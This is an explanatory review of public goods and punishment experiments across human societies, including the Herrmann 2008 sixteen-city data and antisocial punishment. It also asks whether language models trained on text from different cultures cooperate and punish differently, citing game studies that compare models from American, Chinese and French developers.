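# Do the cultural origins of training data shape how language models cooperate and punish?

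## Public goods games, punishment and how language models are trained

A public goods game is an experiment about cooperation. Each member of a small group receives some tokens and privately decides how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and pays it out in equal shares, so a player who put in nothing receives the same share as one who put in everything. Economists use the game as a simple model of paying taxes, working in a team or tackling climate change. In some versions, players can also pay to reduce one another's earnings, which lets the experimenter study punishment.

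People play public goods games differently in different places. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had students in sixteen cities play one version, and players in some of those cities punished generous group members about as harshly as stingy ones. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also play if given a text that states the rules and asks for a number. They learned to produce such answers from an enormous quantity of human writing, and some societies supplied far more of it than others. It is an open question whether models also learn a society's habits of cooperating and punishing from its writing.

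The question matters in practice because models now act for people. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, points to shopping assistants that make purchases and to emerging marketplaces where AI agents act for both buyers and sellers. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, cite an OECD count in which 35 of 36 member countries also used AI in at least one area of government. An agent that shares a budget or computing power with other agents is in something close to a public goods game, and its user may live in a society with quite different expectations from those in the agent's training text.

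Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni (2010), in *Culture and Cooperation*, argue for using games rather than simpler questionnaires because people can describe themselves as cooperative without giving anything up, whereas a generous choice in the laboratory costs them money. This argument holds only partly for models, which cannot spend their winnings. But a model in a game must choose a number with a stated effect on other players, which is closer to what an agent does than rating a sentence from 1 to 5.

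### The rules and the payoffs

The version that Herrmann and colleagues used is the one to know, because Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, has since given it to language models with the same numbers. Four players stay together for ten rounds. In each round every player receives 20 tokens, and all four choose their contributions at the same moment, without knowing who the others are. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whether or not they contributed. (Multiplying the pot by 1.6 and splitting it four ways comes to the same thing.) A player's income for the round is

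income = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

A player who contributes a token loses 0.6 tokens on balance, and the other three gain 1.2 in total. If all four give 20, the pot holds 80 and each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody gives anything, each keeps 20. If three players give 20 and one gives nothing, the pot holds 60, so the three contributors earn 24 each and the fourth earns 20 + 24 = 44. The fourth player is a free rider, someone who takes a share of the pot while contributing little or nothing. A player earns more by giving less, whatever the others do, so four purely selfish players would give nothing and earn 20 each, when they could have earned 32 each by giving everything.

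Most real players are not that selfish, and many are conditional cooperators, meaning they contribute more when others do. *The determinants of trust*, a study with representative samples from six OECD countries, measured this in a similar four-player game. Participants had 10 units each and wrote down what they would give if the others gave 0 on average, then 1, and so on up to 10. The measure is the slope of those answers, which is 1 if a player's contribution rises unit for unit with the others' average and 0 if it doesn't change with that average.

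### Paying to punish

In the punishment version, each round has a second stage. Players see what each of the others contributed and can assign each of them between 0 and 10 deduction points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target, who never learns who assigned it. Within a single round, a selfish player would assign none, because punishing only lowers their own income.

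Punishment can raise the punishers' earnings over several rounds. If each of the three contributors in the earlier example assigns 2 points to the lone free rider, the free rider loses 18 tokens and ends with 26, less than the 32 that full contribution would have earned. The punishers end with 22 each. If the free rider then contributes 20 tokens in the next round, everyone earns 32, and each punisher has spent 2 tokens for a gain of 8 a round.

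The same six points can also reduce a group's cooperation. Suppose one player gives 20 and the other three give 10. The pot holds 50 and pays 20 to each player, so the high contributor earns 20 and the others earn 30. If each of the three then assigns the high contributor 2 points, the high contributor ends with 2 tokens and the punishers with 28. If the high contributor responds by giving only 10 in the next round, the pot holds 40 and everyone earns 10 + 16 = 26. Each punisher has then spent 2 tokens on punishment that lowered their own income from 30 to 26.

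This is antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as costly punishment of a player who contributed at least as much as the punisher. The definition ignores the group average, which can give slightly odd results. If two players give 20 and two give 3, and one of the low contributors punishes the other, that counts as antisocial. In *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, Fu and Putterman instead sort punishment into "perverse" and "normal", and examine which of the two schemes better explains how people react after others punish them.

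Herrmann and colleagues thought revenge was the likely motive for punishing generous players in most places. Free riders who have lost tokens to punishment strike back at cooperators, who are the people most likely to have punished them. Punishers could also want to finish ahead of other players. In the example above, punishment increases their lead over the high contributor from 10 tokens to 26. Some players may resent a generous player for making them look bad, and others may even intend the punishment to encourage still higher contributions. It is far from clear that any of these motives has a counterpart in a language model, so a model and a person could punish the same target for unrelated reasons.

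Each punishment point destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, so high contributions do not guarantee high earnings. Alsobay and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran 360 variants of the game with 7,100 people, changing features such as the number of rounds and whether players could see each other's earnings. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% loss, depending on the variant. A study of language models that reports only contributions therefore does not show whether punishment benefited the group.

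### How a developer makes a model

A language model starts out as a program that predicts text. Its developer, the company or institute that trains it, gathers a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and are unrelated to the tokens in the game. The developer then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make it better at predicting each token from the ones before it. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces the base model. Anything a base model reproduces about sharing or retaliation comes from how people write about them.

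Much of the corpus comes from the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the usual starting point, Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of more than 300 billion pages. The archive has no pages that require a login, so it lacks a lot of social media. Developers then remove duplicates and unwanted material such as forums full of hate speech. The remaining text is a particular selection of human writing that lacks a good deal of informal conversation. Developers usually keep the exact selection private, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out, often even for models whose weights anyone can download.

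Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data for every stage, so readers can see the proportions. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the one after that used 50 or 100 billion tokens to prepare the model for long documents.

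A base model only continues text, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by writing more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it to imitate example answers, then show it pairs of answers with one marked as better, and then use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers also write down principles and train the model to follow them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which used the first two steps of the Olmo procedure, lists 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 pairs.

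*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a total of 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3's post-training, less than 1% of the pretraining text. The difference in time is smaller. Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for the larger base model and about 9 for post-training. The amount of text is also a poor guide to post-training's influence, because this is the stage at which a developer deliberately shapes how the model treats people.

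Post-trained models and base models need different prompts to play the game. Teo asks a post-trained model how many of its 20 tokens it will place in the pot. A base model gets the same rules, but its prompt stops mid-sentence, after "participant P1 places", and the model continues with a number.

### Four meanings of "cultural origin"

Gächter and colleagues define a society's cultural background as the beliefs and values that most of its people hold and pass down largely unchanged from one generation to the next. A language model has no exact equivalent, so its "cultural origin" can refer to its training corpus, its developer or the language in which a user writes to it.

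The "cultural origins" of training data may mean the languages in the corpus. English dominates where figures exist. Nayeem and Rafiei give shares of about 93% for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2, although English makes up only 50–60% of the web. Those models date from 2020 and 2023, so their shares may not reflect the mix in current models.

Cultural origins may also mean the places the text comes from. These are distinct from its language because many societies can share one. The 2008 experiments, for example, had separate groups of players in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, where people write in English. American spelling predominates in the six pretraining corpora that Nayeem and Rafiei audited, with its share of the spellings that differ between American and British English ranging from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books. Spelling is a rough clue to where a writer learned English,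 but it doesn't show what the writer thinks of fare dodging.

Text in a language can also come from governments whose citizens mostly speak another one. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched large web corpora for state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. The English corpus held 8.3 million pages from Russian outlets and 2.4 million from Chinese ones. The corpus covering all other languages held about 0.4 million pages from the Chinese outlets. State media made up less than 1% of the English pages but 17.8% of the Uyghur ones. Li and colleagues cite some evidence that such sources affect models. In an experiment by Waight and others, further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. However, this effect concerns opinions about a government,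 which are very different from decisions to punish a generous stranger.

The developer's country is the easiest of the four to look up but probably the hardest to interpret. It can affect a model through law and company policy. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* that the Chinese government requires domestic models to embed socialist values, while in the United States company leaders decide what counts as harm. But a Chinese company may well train on many of the same web pages as an American one, in which case their models would differ mostly because of post-training.

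The last candidate is the prompt language, meaning the language someone uses to address the model. Changing it doesn't alter the corpus or the weights, so at most it brings out a different part of what the model has already learned.

Researchers have mostly varied what is easy to change, such as the prompt language, which requires only a translation. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player relative of the public goods game, in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The prompts differed in more than language, however. The Arabic and Chinese versions describe the outcomes as penalties but then instruct the player to maximise a reward, so Han and colleagues treat the five versions as five different stimuli. Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding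 LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, also varied the prompt language, using a public goods game in English and Vietnamese. Assigning a persona, an instruction to answer as a person of some nationality, is even easier and also leaves the training data unchanged.

Game studies that compare developers vary the developer's country, often unintentionally. Affonso tested 25 models from seven companies, whose corpora and post-training may also differ. Survey studies can separate these factors better. Haslett and colleagues questioned ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones in both Chinese and English, with and without a persona. This design separates the developer's country from the prompt language, but not from the corpus.

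Teo's games vary none of the four. All the models are from the Qwen 2.5 family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and differ only in size and in whether they have had post-training. This makes them a useful control, because when two of them punish differently, the origin of the corpus cannot be the reason. Similarly, a base model and its post-trained version share the same pretraining corpus, so any change in behaviour comes from the later training.

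The geographic origin of the training text is the difficult factor to test, because varying it properly means training models from scratch on different corpora. No published study appears to have done that and then had the models play the punishment game.

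## How cooperation and punishment differ between human societies

The main evidence on national differences in the punishment game is still a 2008 experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, who recruited 1,120 undergraduates in sixteen cities across fifteen countries. The students played for real money, and most played ten rounds without punishment before ten rounds with it.

Using students made the cities easier to compare. The players were of similar age, had middle-class or upper-middle-class backgrounds and mostly did not know each other, so age or wealth is unlikely to explain a difference between Boston and Muscat. But undergraduates at one university may not be typical of their country, so the results are weaker evidence about Greeks or Omanis in general.

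The table lists the average contribution in each city, out of 20 tokens, from the city where Herrmann and colleagues found the least antisocial punishment (Boston) to the one where they found the most (Muscat). The numbers of players come from *Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment* (Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni, 2019), which reanalyzes the same data.

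| City | Players | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 56 | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 40 | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 56 | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 96 | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Chengdu | 96 | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 92 | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Bonn | 60 | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 68 | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovs'k | 44 | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
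| Seoul | 84 | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Istanbul | 64 | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 68 | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 152 | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 48 | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 44 | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 52 | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

Without punishment, students in Copenhagen contributed the most and students in Melbourne the least. Students in Minsk and Muscat contributed more than students in Boston, so the differences did not follow any familiar grouping of cities. Contributions fell over the ten rounds in almost every city.

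With punishment, contributions held steady or rose over the rounds, but their levels differed widely between cities. Students in Boston contributed 90% of their tokens, while students in Athens contributed 29%. The gap between the highest and lowest city was 12.3 tokens, compared with 6.6 without punishment, when Melbourne contributed the least. An experiment without punishment would therefore have shown only about half of the gap.

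The option to punish raised contributions in eleven cities, at least by a weak test of statistical significance, and made no significant difference in the other five. In comparable earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe, it had always raised contributions.

### Who punished whom

Players everywhere punished free riders to a fairly similar degree, and differences between cities only approached significance (p = 0.059). In Boston, for example, players spent an average of 0.96 tokens on punishing someone who had given 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens on someone who had given 11 to 20 less. Antisocial punishment, in which players punish someone who gave more than they did, varied significantly between cities (p < 0.001). There was very little of it in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but a lot in Riyadh, Athens and Muscat.

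Participants contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment. The rank correlation is −0.90, where −1 would mean the two orderings were exact opposites. Antisocial punishment doesn't fully predict the results in individual cities, though. Seoul had slightly more of it than Dnipropetrovs'k, yet the option to punish raised contributions by 6.8 tokens in Seoul and by 0.3 in Dnipropetrovs'k.

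The pattern also appears among groups within the same city. Among groups with similar initial contributions, later contributions were about 1.3 tokens lower for each extra point of average antisocial punishment and about 0.5 tokens higher for each extra point of punishment for free riding.

Students in Muscat did not single out cooperators for punishment. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, used the same data to measure how much punishment players received at each level of contribution, whatever the punisher had given. The result is a targeting slope, the change in the punishment a player receives for each extra token they contribute. A positive slope would mean that high contributors receive more punishment.

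Andrews found no city where giving more led to more punishment. Each extra token a player contributed generally reduced the punishment they received by 0.05 to 0.10 tokens, so a player who gave all 20 would receive 1 to 2 tokens less punishment than a player who gave nothing. In Riyadh and Muscat, there was no significant relationship between contribution and punishment. Students there seem to have punished without much regard to what the target had contributed, rather than out of a preference for hurting generous people.

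The two analyses are compatible partly because free riders also punish each other. Andrews found that they did this more often than they punished cooperators, and the 2008 definition of antisocial punishment includes punishment between equal contributors. A city's score therefore combines punishment of generous players with punishment among free riders.

The averages also hide large differences between individuals. Bruhin and colleagues fitted a statistical model that sorts players into types by how they punish, and found that two types described the data best. About 65% of players punished only free riders, while 35% also punished people who had given at least as much as they had. This second type made up less than 20% of players in Nottingham and Copenhagen and more than 50% in Muscat and Riyadh, so even the cities at the extremes had many players of both types. In the journal version,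 Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2020) first excluded the 17.7% of players who never punished, and estimated the second type's share at 30.3%.

Southern Europe fits this account less well. Only 24% of the players in Athens and Istanbul belonged to the second type, yet average spending on antisocial punishment there was the second highest of the six cultural areas. A fairly small number of harsh punishers may have raised the average.

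A group's earnings depended heavily on its mix of types. Groups with no players of the second type earned 25.5 tokens per player per round, while groups made up entirely of that type earned 15.0, less than the 20 that players keep if nobody contributes or punishes.

### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues then looked for features of a country that might predict how its students punished. One was the strength of its norms of civic cooperation, meaning how strongly people condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. They measured this with the World Values Survey, in which representative samples of residents rate how justified each of these is on a ten-point scale. In the version they used, 10 means "never justified", and the countries they studied averaged between 6.91 and 9.79, nearly the whole range found across 81 countries.

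The other predictor was the rule of law, an index of how far people trust and obey a country's laws, police and courts. Countries in the experiment scored from −1.23 to 1.96, but the lowest score worldwide was −2.20, so the sample left out the countries where the rule of law is weakest.

A connection is plausible. Someone who finds fare dodging unacceptable may see free riding in the game as similar, and may think that a contributor has done nothing to deserve a fine. Someone who trusts the courts may feel less need for revenge.

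The regressions use both scores to predict how many points a player assigned, holding constant the contributions of everyone in the group, the round and the player's social background. Because players can't assign fewer than zero points, these are Tobit regressions, which estimate an underlying inclination to punish that leads to actual punishment only when it is above zero. The coefficients are on the scale of that inclination, so they can't be read directly as points.

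In a model that included both civic norms and the rule of law, stronger civic norms were associated with harsher punishment of free riders (a coefficient of 0.37) and milder antisocial punishment (−0.74). A stronger rule of law was also associated with milder antisocial punishment (−0.62), but had no clear association with punishment of free riders (0.07).

The regression for antisocial punishment contains 19,850 decisions, which makes it look more certain than it is. Civic norms and the rule of law vary only between countries, so each can have at most fifteen different values, and one unusual city could change the result a good deal. The standard errors allow for group members' influence on each other, but not for whatever else all the groups in a city have in common. The countries are also not fully independent cases, since Boston, Nottingham and Melbourne share a language and a lot of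 history.

The predictors are also hard to tell apart. The coefficient on civic norms shrank from −1.09 to −0.74 when Herrmann and colleagues added the rule of law to the regression. They also found that antisocial punishment varied with several other national indicators, including one for individualism. Civic norms may affect punishment directly, or they may be correlated with something else that does, such as income.

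*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* warns that low cooperation in a society's groups might result from antisocial punishment rather than cause it. The first round of the punishment game offers some evidence on this, because nobody had yet been punished. In cities where students contributed less in that round, students went on to spend more on antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.78). The students must therefore have differed in some way before the punishing started, though they may have differed only in how much punishment they expected.

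The results from the sixteen cities are good evidence that antisocial punishment varies with the society people live in, but much weaker evidence that poor courts or lax attitudes to tax evasion cause it.

### Adults in small-scale societies

University students are an unusual group in any country. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) tested 1,762 adults from fifteen populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya, city dwellers in Accra and people in Missouri. The stake in each game was one day's local wage.

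These games were simpler than the public goods game. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of the money to another, who decides in advance which offers to accept. Rejecting an offer leaves both with nothing, so the second player gives up money to punish the first. In the third-party game, a bystander can pay to take money from a player who divided the stake unfairly. If the stake is $100, the bystander starts with $50 and can pay $10 to take $30 from the first player. If the first player had kept $90, they would end with $60 and the bystander with $40. The amounts scale with the stake.

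In every population, people punished less often as offers rose towards an even split, but the amount of punishment varied widely. In five populations, fewer than 15% of people rejected an offer of a tenth of the stake, while in four others more than 60% did. About 28% of bystanders among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza paid to punish someone who had given nothing, compared with more than 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya.

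Henrich and colleagues found that differences between populations accounted for 34% of the variation in the lowest offer people would accept, and for 38% of the equivalent variation in the third-party game. Age, sex, education, household size, income and wealth could not explain most of these differences. People from the same population also differed a lot.

The result closest to antisocial punishment is that, in six of the fourteen non-student populations, people became more likely to reject an offer as it rose above half the stake. In two of these populations, around half or more of people turned down the entire stake. Willingness to give up money to hurt a generous person therefore also appears outside student samples and public goods games. The motives could still differ, since someone might refuse a very large gift out of suspicion, whereas contributors in the 2008 experiment were not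 offering a gift to anyone in particular.

Populations that punished stinginess more also gave more in a third game, where the recipient could not reject the offer or punish the giver. In the 2008 experiment, by contrast, the cities with the most antisocial punishment cooperated least. Cooperation seems to depend less on how much a society punishes than on whom it punishes.

All of these games involve anonymous strangers, so they miss much of the punishment that happens in everyday life. *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, by Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, examined ethnographic texts about sixty mostly nonindustrial societies and found punishment by third parties in about 94% of them. Punishment on behalf of relatives was more common where kinship organises more of social life. A society could enforce norms strictly in this way and still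 show little punishment in a laboratory game between strangers.

### Beliefs or preferences

People in two countries can contribute different amounts because they want different things or because they expect different things from others. Suppose two players are both willing to match the average contribution of their group. If one expects an average of 15 tokens and the other expects 5, they will give 15 and 5, even though their preferences are identical.

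Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies*, asked students in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey what they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, and what average they expected. The researchers combined the two answers to predict each student's contribution and compared the prediction with what the student actually gave. All the games lasted a single round, so nobody could build a reputation or take revenge.

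Most students in all four countries were conditional cooperators, and their attitudes were similar. The predictions matched the actual contributions well. But British and American students expected more from others and therefore gave more. In surveys, about 5% of people in the United Kingdom and 6% in the United States think that most people are trying to take advantage of them, compared with 14% in Turkey and 20% in Morocco. Such experiences may well have shaped what the students expected in the laboratory.

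Earlier work gives some support to the similarity of attitudes. *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies* (Weber, Beranek and colleagues, 2021), a working paper, compared twenty samples from Western societies with five from elsewhere. Conditional cooperators made up 59% of the Western samples and 51% of the others, but the difference was not significant. Free riders were somewhat more common outside the West, at 21% against 12%.

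Weber and colleagues also found about the same amount of antisocial punishment in all four countries. This is hard to reconcile with a simple cultural explanation of the 2008 results, in which there was a good deal of it in Istanbul and very little in Boston and Nottingham. The difference between countries may develop partly over repeated rounds, as players react to being punished. Repetition can't explain all of it, because earlier single-round experiments described in the working paper found antisocial punishment in Russia and hardly any in Switzerland.

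Expectations also affect how people enforce rules on strangers. In *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025) had people in the United Kingdom and India watch a prisoner's dilemma, after which they could pay to punish the players. Some observed alone and others in groups, and in one version the observers could also punish each other for how they had punished. In both countries, observers gave the heaviest punishment to players who defected when their partner cooperated.

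Each British observer punished less when other observers could also punish, but total punishment was still larger. When observers could punish each other, the British punished those who had let an exploiter off and those who had punished someone undeserving. Indian observers strongly punished only those who had let an exploiter off, and they punished less overall. Kamei and colleagues calculate that the expected punishment made exploiting a cooperative partner unprofitable in the United Kingdom but not in India.

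They chose the two countries because extended family ties have historically been much tighter in India. They suggest that Indian observers were following a weaker norm about punishing strangers, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for this. Because the two countries differ in so many ways, comparing them can hardly show which difference matters.

### Why punish a generous player?

Retaliation is the explanation for antisocial punishment with the most direct support. Herrmann and colleagues tested whether players who were punished more in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. The effect was clear in seven cities, weak in two and not significant in the remaining seven. Because punishment was anonymous, players who retaliated had to guess who had punished them. Ideas about honour might also make retaliation more common in some societies. Otto (2026), in *The cultural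 foundations of cooperation enforcement*, used data on 128 preindustrial societies and 272 present-day regions, and found that people rely more on revenge where their sense of honour requires a victim to respond. But retaliation can't explain antisocial punishment in games that last a single round.

Some people may punish to get ahead. Because a punishment point cost the target more than the punisher, punishing anyone widened the punisher's lead or narrowed the gap. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013), in *Homo homini lupus?*, argue that antisocial punishment is a form of competition for status, and review experiments that changed its price. In a Swiss experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, it disappeared when punisher and target lost the same amount, as one would expect if people cared about the gap. However, Egas and Riedl found that it still made up 13% of all punishment among Dutch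 speakers when the punisher lost three times as much as the target, which a wish to get ahead of the target can't explain. When punishing was cheap, it made up 28%.

People may also punish because they worry about falling behind. *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* found that, in a two-player game in which one player could steal from the other, players in India punished innocent partners about ten times as much as players in the United States did. The Indian players punished thieves and innocent partners at about the same rate, but they punished thieves more when the theft left them with less money than the thief.

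Generous players can also make others look bad. In *Why hate the good guy?*, Pleasant and Barclay tested this by telling some groups that players would later be chosen as partners for another cooperative task. Those groups punished high contributors more than groups with no later task did. They ruled out confusion and differences in contributions as the reason. Because the researchers created the competition, this experiment is better evidence of a cause than a correlation between cities.

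Antisocial punishment could also enforce conformity rather than generosity. Players might punish anyone who cooperates more or less than most people do. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* tested this idea by varying how many players cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. If people punished nonconformists, cooperators should have been punished most when they were rare, but they were punished more when cooperation was common. The result may not apply to groups of four, where the pressure to conform could be stronger than between two players.

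Or the punisher may want an already decent contributor to give even more. In most of the 2008 cities, people who had contributed more received less antisocial punishment, which fits this motive. Sylwester and colleagues note that in twelve of the sixteen cities, people who received antisocial punishment did not contribute less afterward. They suggest that these people may have assumed that a cooperator had punished them and that they deserved it.

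Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that people in more collectivist societies may treat anonymous strangers as outsiders, and they found more antisocial punishment in those societies. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* found that people favour their compatriots over foreigners to a similar degree in all the countries studied. This is only weak evidence against the suggestion, because the other players in Herrmann and colleagues' 2008 study were strangers from the same university, not foreigners.

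Most of these experiments explain why antisocial punishment happens, but not why it is more common in Muscat than in Boston. For example, Pleasant and Barclay showed that competition increases it, but nobody has shown that students in Muscat felt more competitive. Retaliation is probably the best candidate for explaining the difference between cities, because the evidence for it comes from the 2008 games themselves and it could build up over ten rounds.

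### How much depends on the rules of the game

Changing the design of the game can greatly change the effect of punishment, even when the country stays the same. Alsobay and colleagues varied fourteen features of the public goods game at once, including group size (2 to 20 players), the number of rounds (1 to 30), the cost of punishment and whether players could chat. They ran each combination with and without punishment and recruited all the participants through two online platforms.

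On average, the option to punish raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody contributes everything. The effects ranged from large gains to large losses, both in these experiments and in a second wave that repeated each set of rules 8 to 12 times.

Communication was the best predictor of whether punishment would help. The next best predictors were whether the tokens started out in the players' own accounts or in the pot, and whether players had to give all or nothing. The effect of one feature could also depend on another. For instance, longer games made punishment more effective, but how much more depended on whether players could communicate.

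The 2008 experiment used one of these games. Since the rules were the same in every city, they can't explain why Boston and Athens differed. But nobody knows whether the cities would rank the same under different rules, for example if the students could talk to each other. The finding that punishment did not work in Athens may therefore hold only for this game.

In *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, Fatas and Mateu (2015) compared two versions of a game in Southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is traditionally high. In the standard version, antisocial punishment undermined cooperation, as it had in 2008. In the other, the lowest contribution in the group determined what everyone received. Participants punished much less in this version, contributions rose substantially and the group ended up better off.

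The amount of antisocial punishment also depends on the experiment's rules. *The cost of noise* reports online experiments in which the outcome of punishment was partly random. Players punished more, much of the increase was antisocial, and cooperation did not improve. Comparing antisocial punishment in two countries is therefore risky if the experiments used different rules.

Some cultural pattern appears across studies with different designs. A meta-analysis of eighteen societies, described in the review *Punishment: one tool, many uses*, found that the option to punish increased cooperation more in wealthier, high-trust societies than in poorer, low-trust ones. It also found signs that studies with a positive effect were more likely to be published, so the true effects may be smaller.

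### What an analogous difference between models would look like

In the cities studied in 2008, students punished free riders about equally harshly and differed mainly in how much they punished people who gave as much as they did or more. To show a similar difference, models trained on text from different societies would have to differ in whom they punish when playing under identical rules. A model that punishes everyone twice as much as another does would not reproduce this pattern. Two models that differ only in how much they contribute would not reproduce it either, because how much students in a city contributed when punishment was unavailable had little to do with how much they punished people who gave as much as they did or more.

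Human targeting slopes range from about −0.10 to around zero, which gives a rough benchmark for models. A model with a slope near zero would resemble the students in Riyadh or Muscat only if it also punished a fair amount, since a model that never punishes has a slope of zero too. A clearly positive slope would mean that the model punishes generous players more than stingy ones, which students did not do in any of the sixteen cities.

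If civic norms pass from a society into its writing and then into a model, antisocial punishment should be more common in models trained on text from places where those norms are weak. Comparing a single pair of models would not establish this, because two models can easily differ for reasons unrelated to culture.

A language model may give nearly the same answer each time, so it could match the average punishment in Muscat without reproducing the variation among the students there. If much of human antisocial punishment is retaliation, a single-round test could miss the differences between cities even in models that had learned them, because there would be no earlier punishment to retaliate against. Researchers can compare models with people decision by decision, because Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2017) have made the data from all sixteen cities public.

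## Cooperation in games played by models from different developers

Several studies have had models from different countries play the same games. In the largest, Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Four of the developers are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta), two are Chinese (DeepSeek and Alibaba) and one is French (Mistral).

Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 points and the other earns nothing. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the total number of rounds and the results so far. The options had neutral labels such as J and F.

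Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso labels these as prisoner's dilemma rates in one figure, but according to the supplementary tables they cover all ten cooperation games. In the meta-analyses Affonso cites, people cooperated about 37% of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas and contributed an average of about 38% of their tokens in public goods games.

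The table lists cheaper and more capable models separately because they faced different opponents. The number of models is in brackets.

| Developer | Country | Cheaper models | More capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 39.3–39.8% (2) | 69.0–71.5% (4) |
| OpenAI | United States | 1.5–50.3% (5) | 23.0–53.7% (3) |
| Google | United States | 8.3–56.8% (4) | 35.7–56.2% (2) |
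| Meta | United States | 19.9% (1) | none |
| DeepSeek | China | 31.0–36.6% (2) | none |
| Alibaba | China | 49.4% (1) | none |
| Mistral | France | 37.5% (1) | none |

The cooperation rates of these models do not group by country. The average is 39.5% for the 21 American models, 39.0% for the three Chinese models and 37.5% for the French one. Among the cheaper models alone, the Chinese and French models look somewhat more cooperative because the American average is only 27.6%, but three American models that hardly cooperated at all (GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) lower that average. All the Chinese rates fall well within the American range.

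The models' responses to their opponents didn't divide by the developer's country either. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash cooperated 70.7% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 7.4% of the time after a defection, much like Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 (68.5% and 5.1%). DeepSeek R1 was more forgiving, at 50.7% and 22.8%, and was closest to Mistral's Ministral 14B (48.3% and 24.1%). Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more often after a defection than after cooperation.

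A study with only one model per country can easily make a difference between models look like a difference between countries. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) had small models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba play 121 single-round games with varying payoffs. Mistral's model cooperated 72% of the time, Alibaba's Qwen 57% and Meta's Llama 40%, compared with 48% for visitors to a games festival in Barcelona who had played the same games. In Affonso's games, however, the Qwen model cooperated more than the Mistral one, so the Mistral model's higher rate in this study may not reflect a French inclination to cooperate.

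Cera Palatsi and colleagues attribute the differences to the models' architecture and training, since all three models learned from similar internet-scale text, but they did not test this explanation. They also found that the results depended heavily on how they collected answers. When Llama had to reply with just a letter, its choices looked almost random. Its choices resembled human ones only after the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning and filtered out answers with logical errors.

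### Different opponents and small samples

Some of the gaps in Affonso's results arise because the models faced different opponents. The sixteen cheaper models played one another, themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials for each pairing in each game. The nine more capable models played only the fixed strategies, with a single trial each. The fixed strategies include always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

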